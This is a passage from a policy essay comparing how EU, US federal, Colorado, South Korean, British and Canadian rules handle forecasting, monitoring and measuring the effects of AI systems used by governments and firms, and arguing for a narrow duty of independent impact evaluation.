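The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must investigate and correct the fault, but it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

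An incident report involves a causal question about a single event, because a provider must report once it finds a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If a family lost its home after a false flag, the investigation could establish whether the flag led to the eviction, but not whether evictions were more common under the system than when investigators relied on tip-offs. Gill-Pedro describes the monitoring duties as a way to assess a system's "actual impact" in retrospect, but this is true only of effects that people can recognise without a comparison.

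Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The articles on monitoring and incident reports formally took effect |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission must have published guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
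| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring and benefits, including the Article 27 assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Public authorities' older systems must comply |

The monitoring and incident articles appear to bind no one yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. If the city installed its software before then and nobody significantly changed the design, the city would have until August 2030 to comply, six years after the Act came into force.

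The penalty for skipping the assessment required by Article 27 depends on the country. RGPD's *Article 99 Penalties* lists the duties whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The list includes the general duties of providers and deployers but not Article 27, and the 2026 amendment did not add it. Member states must set their own penalties for other breaches, and each decides whether and how much to fine public bodies.

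### The American memorandum and the April 2026 deadline

US federal agencies follow a memorandum that OMB issued in April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually known by its number, M-25-21. Its main requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

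Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions that resemble real use. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data, and a reviewer elsewhere in the agency must check it for gaps. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for harm and for changes in how it works, train the staff who use it, and give people a way to appeal. Because the assessment includes an expected benefit, a later evaluator has more to test than with the European assessment.

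An agency that does not comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The National Archives will grant a waiver only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, National Law Review reports. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies also compile a yearly inventory of their AI uses, with limited exceptions. The memorandum does not provide for fines or an outside regulator.

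Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or shut the systems down. The news site FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some had reclassified systems they had previously counted as high-impact.

Reclassification removes the extra duties at once. It may be correct, for instance if the tool only summarises documents. But agencies classify their own systems, and a deadline gives them a reason to choose the lighter category. FedScoop had earlier reviewed agencies' plans and found that agencies differed in how carefully they decided which uses were high-impact. Neither article shows how good the tests and assessments were.

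The memorandum also rests on executive authority, and Ho and colleagues point out that any new administration can reinterpret or rescind such rules. The memorandum itself replaced one that the Biden administration had issued only a year earlier, also under executive authority.

### The Evidence Act and the missing evaluations

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, or Evidence Act, which Congress has already passed, could fill the gap. It requires agencies to write a learning agenda, which lists the main questions they need to answer to improve their programmes, and an evaluation plan, which describes the studies that will answer those questions. Agencies must also appoint an evaluation officer. OMB's guidance on the Act treats randomised trials and quasi-experiments as the best way to measure impact.

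The Act covers "significant" evaluations and lets agencies decide which ones qualify. OMB suggests agencies consider how important a programme is to their mission, how much it costs or how many people it serves, and whether a study would fill an important gap in knowledge. By these criteria, an evaluation of software that screens travellers at the border would seem clearly to qualify.

Ho and colleagues checked agencies' most recent evaluation plans. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that affected people's rights, including traveller screening, facial recognition and fraud detection. Its 2025 evaluation plan covers none of them and does not contain the term "AI". The plans of seven other agencies do not mention evaluating AI either: the Social Security Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, and the departments of Labor, the Interior, Health and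 Human Services, Justice, and Agriculture. The Department of Veterans Affairs does plan to use past records and interviews to study how widely it has adopted digital health tools, including AI, but adoption does not show whether patients are better off.

An agency may evaluate AI even if its plan doesn't mention it, because plans list only the studies an agency considers most important. Some plans also predate the 2025 memorandum. But the Departments of Labor, Justice, and Health and Human Services left AI out of their plans for 2026 as well, when they were already using it widely.

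Money is part of the explanation. The commission that proposed the Act wanted agencies to be able to set aside a small share of programme budgets for evaluation. Congress instead told them to use "existing procedures and systems". The Labor Department planned 26 projects for 2023 and 2024, or 13 a year, and two for 2026. The federal government has also closed its Office of Evaluation Sciences, a small central team that had completed more than 120 evaluations across agencies since 2015.

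### Colorado and South Korea

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI, covering systems that help make important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. As passed, the law requires deployers to assess each system's impact, with a focus on discrimination, every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Deployers must also review each system annually for discrimination and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days if they find any. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can demand to see an assessment. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees are exempt from most of these duties if they do not train the system on their own data.

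Colorado's legislators later postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, partly to give themselves another session to revise it. The duties described here come from the 2024 text, so deployers in the state should check for later changes.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on encouragement. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must "make efforts" to assess its effect on people's basic rights beforehand. Government bodies are supposed to favour assessed products when choosing such systems, so a company that skips the assessment risks losing government customers. The law also requires these companies to manage risks, have a person oversee the AI and document what they have done. Fines can reach 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government said it would not impose them for at least the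 first year.

Giving assessed AI systems preference in public purchasing could work better than a small fine, because a public contract may be worth far more than 30 million won. But if buyers only check that an assessment exists, companies have little reason to write a good one.

### Advice without a duty in the United Kingdom

British data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, and the regulator can fine an organisation that fails to do one. No general law requires an impact evaluation, though the Treasury guidance, published in December 2024, recommends that departments do one.

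The British government's Evaluation Task Force announced the guidance in *New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of AI Tools*. The announcement promotes randomised trials and distinguishes them from tests of a tool's quality, safety and accuracy, which digital specialists usually carry out. Two of its three examples of good practice are studies of private companies' customer-support workers and software developers, and the third concerns chatbots in public services, which suggests that British departments had few trials of their own to cite.

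Published evaluations since then are mixed. In 2025 the Government Digital Service reported on a three-month trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. There was no comparison group for this figure, and such self-reported estimates have proved unreliable among both METR's programmers and Colorado's benefits adjudicators. Staff in the Department for Business and Trade's own Copilot trial also reported saving time, but the department found no robust evidence that this had made them more productive.

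Both trials began before the guidance appeared, so they provide little evidence of whether departments now follow it. They do show why it matters, because a minister who read only the first report could multiply 26 minutes by half a million civil servants and claim a very large time saving. The second department looked for a gain in output and did not find one.

### How often the law asks for a comparison

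| Rules | Forecast | Monitoring | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required of public bodies and some firms from December 2027 | Required of providers and deployers | Not required |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Required for high-impact AI | Required | Not required |
| US Evidence Act | Not required | Not required | Agencies must plan evaluations but choose the subjects |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | Required every year | Yearly review for discrimination | Not required |
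| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies must make efforts | Risk management required | Not required |
| United Kingdom | Required for high-risk uses of personal data | Advised | Advised |
| Canada's directive | Required | Required | Departments publish how well a system meets its aims, with no comparison required |

Five of the seven sets of rules require some kind of forecast, and five require monitoring or something close to it. None requires a deployer to compare a particular AI system's results with what would have happened without it. The Evidence Act comes closest to requiring this, but agencies can satisfy it without evaluating any AI. M-25-21 requires agencies to compare a system with the existing process, but only in the assessment they write before deployment. The table leaves out industry-specific rules. Medical device regulators, for instance, sometimes ask for evidence from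 trials.

One reason for this pattern is that an official can quickly check whether a form exists, whereas a comparison with offices that do not use the system may take years and require their cooperation. Another is the purpose of the law. Gill-Pedro explains that the AI Act's rules for providers serve mainly to let products circulate freely within the EU. Such a law needs to establish whether a product meets common requirements, but a product can meet them all without improving anything for the people it affects.

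### Whether to make impact evaluation compulsory

The best argument for making evaluation compulsory comes from the United States, where agencies have had a law that favours evaluation, guidance that recommends trials, and hundreds of AI systems to study, yet their plans rarely mention AI. Ho and colleagues say from experience that learning agendas tend to grow to include everyone's priorities, then drift towards easy or unimportant questions. They propose that agencies treat high-impact AI as "significant" under the Evidence Act unless there is a reason not to, which would need no new statute.

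If one city pays to evaluate a fraud tool, every other city considering the same tool benefits from the result, so each city has a reason to wait for another to pay. A legal duty to evaluate or a shared fund for evaluations would remove that reason.

Cost is the obvious objection. Federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024 and labelled more than a tenth of them as affecting rights or safety. If evaluating each of those took one person a year, the government would need at least 170 evaluators, and the Treasury has fewer than five. One study could serve several agencies with similar tools, but even half as many evaluators would be unrealistic without new money. The set-aside that Congress left out would help. One per cent of a programme's $10 million annual budget is $100,000, enough to add a comparison group to a pilot the agency was already paying for.

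Small deployers may have too few cases to learn anything. By the formula used for the grant trial, showing that fraud software raises upheld findings from 5 to 12 per 100 investigations takes about 245 investigations with the software and 245 without it, ignoring clustering. A city that carries out 2,000 investigations a year could finish in three months, but a town with 100 a year would need almost five years, by which time the vendor would have replaced the software. Ten such towns could finish a joint study in about six months, so a law would do better to make small deployers contribute data to joint studies than to make each run its own trial.

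Developers worry more about speed, because a compulsory evaluation could delay a useful tool. Ho and colleagues accept that procedure for its own sake is a danger, but they argue that evaluation can also speed up adoption by making vendors compete on results and giving buyers confidence in the tools that work. Their argument is convincing for office software, which researchers can test quickly, but less convincing for systems that take years to evaluate, like the one in the MASAI trial. For those systems, a staged roll-out would make more sense than a ban until the results are in.

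Requiring an evaluation does little if the deployer can choose a friendly evaluator. Ho and colleagues cite a field experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and others on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported that pollution was within the legal limit when it was not. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, the reports became more truthful and the factories polluted less. The choice of evaluator probably matters more for AI, because an AI evaluation is harder to check than a smokestack reading. The same problem could arise under M-25-21, since the reviewer works for the agency whose system is under review.

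An independent body could assign evaluators in a similar way. Ho and colleagues propose a fund to pay for early studies and a non-profit modelled on MDRC, which tested American social programmes. Private funding would protect such a body from the fate of the Office of Evaluation Sciences. However, AI companies and their investors are among the most likely donors, so the body would need rules on whose money it could accept.

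The most serious objection is that agencies would turn evaluation into paperwork, as many did with the goals and reports required by the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, although some used the law for serious planning. OMB had to review the plans while its management staff was shrinking, and agencies were under pressure from another law to collect less information from the public. The 1993 law was also meant to link results to budgets, which gave agencies a reason to set easy goals. Congress amended it in 2010 to get managers to use the data. Later surveys by the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, found that agencies had recently evaluated only a minority of programmes and that managers' use of performance information had changed little.

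Compulsory impact evaluation could easily become a formality too. An agency could measure something trivial, such as whether staff like the tool, or run a trial too small to detect harm and report that it had found none. A comparison group makes this harder because the agency cannot choose how well the offices in that group perform, but the agency still chooses which outcome to measure and how large the sample is.

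A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Governments could require a full evaluation only for systems that affect people's income, liberty, health or family life and handle enough cases for a clear result. The deployer would not choose the evaluator. Deployers of other systems that affect the public would have to make a later evaluation possible by recording a baseline, writing the right to test the system into the contract and, where possible, introducing the system in stages. An agency that decided not to evaluate a high-stakes system would have to publish its reasons before launch, while others could still object.
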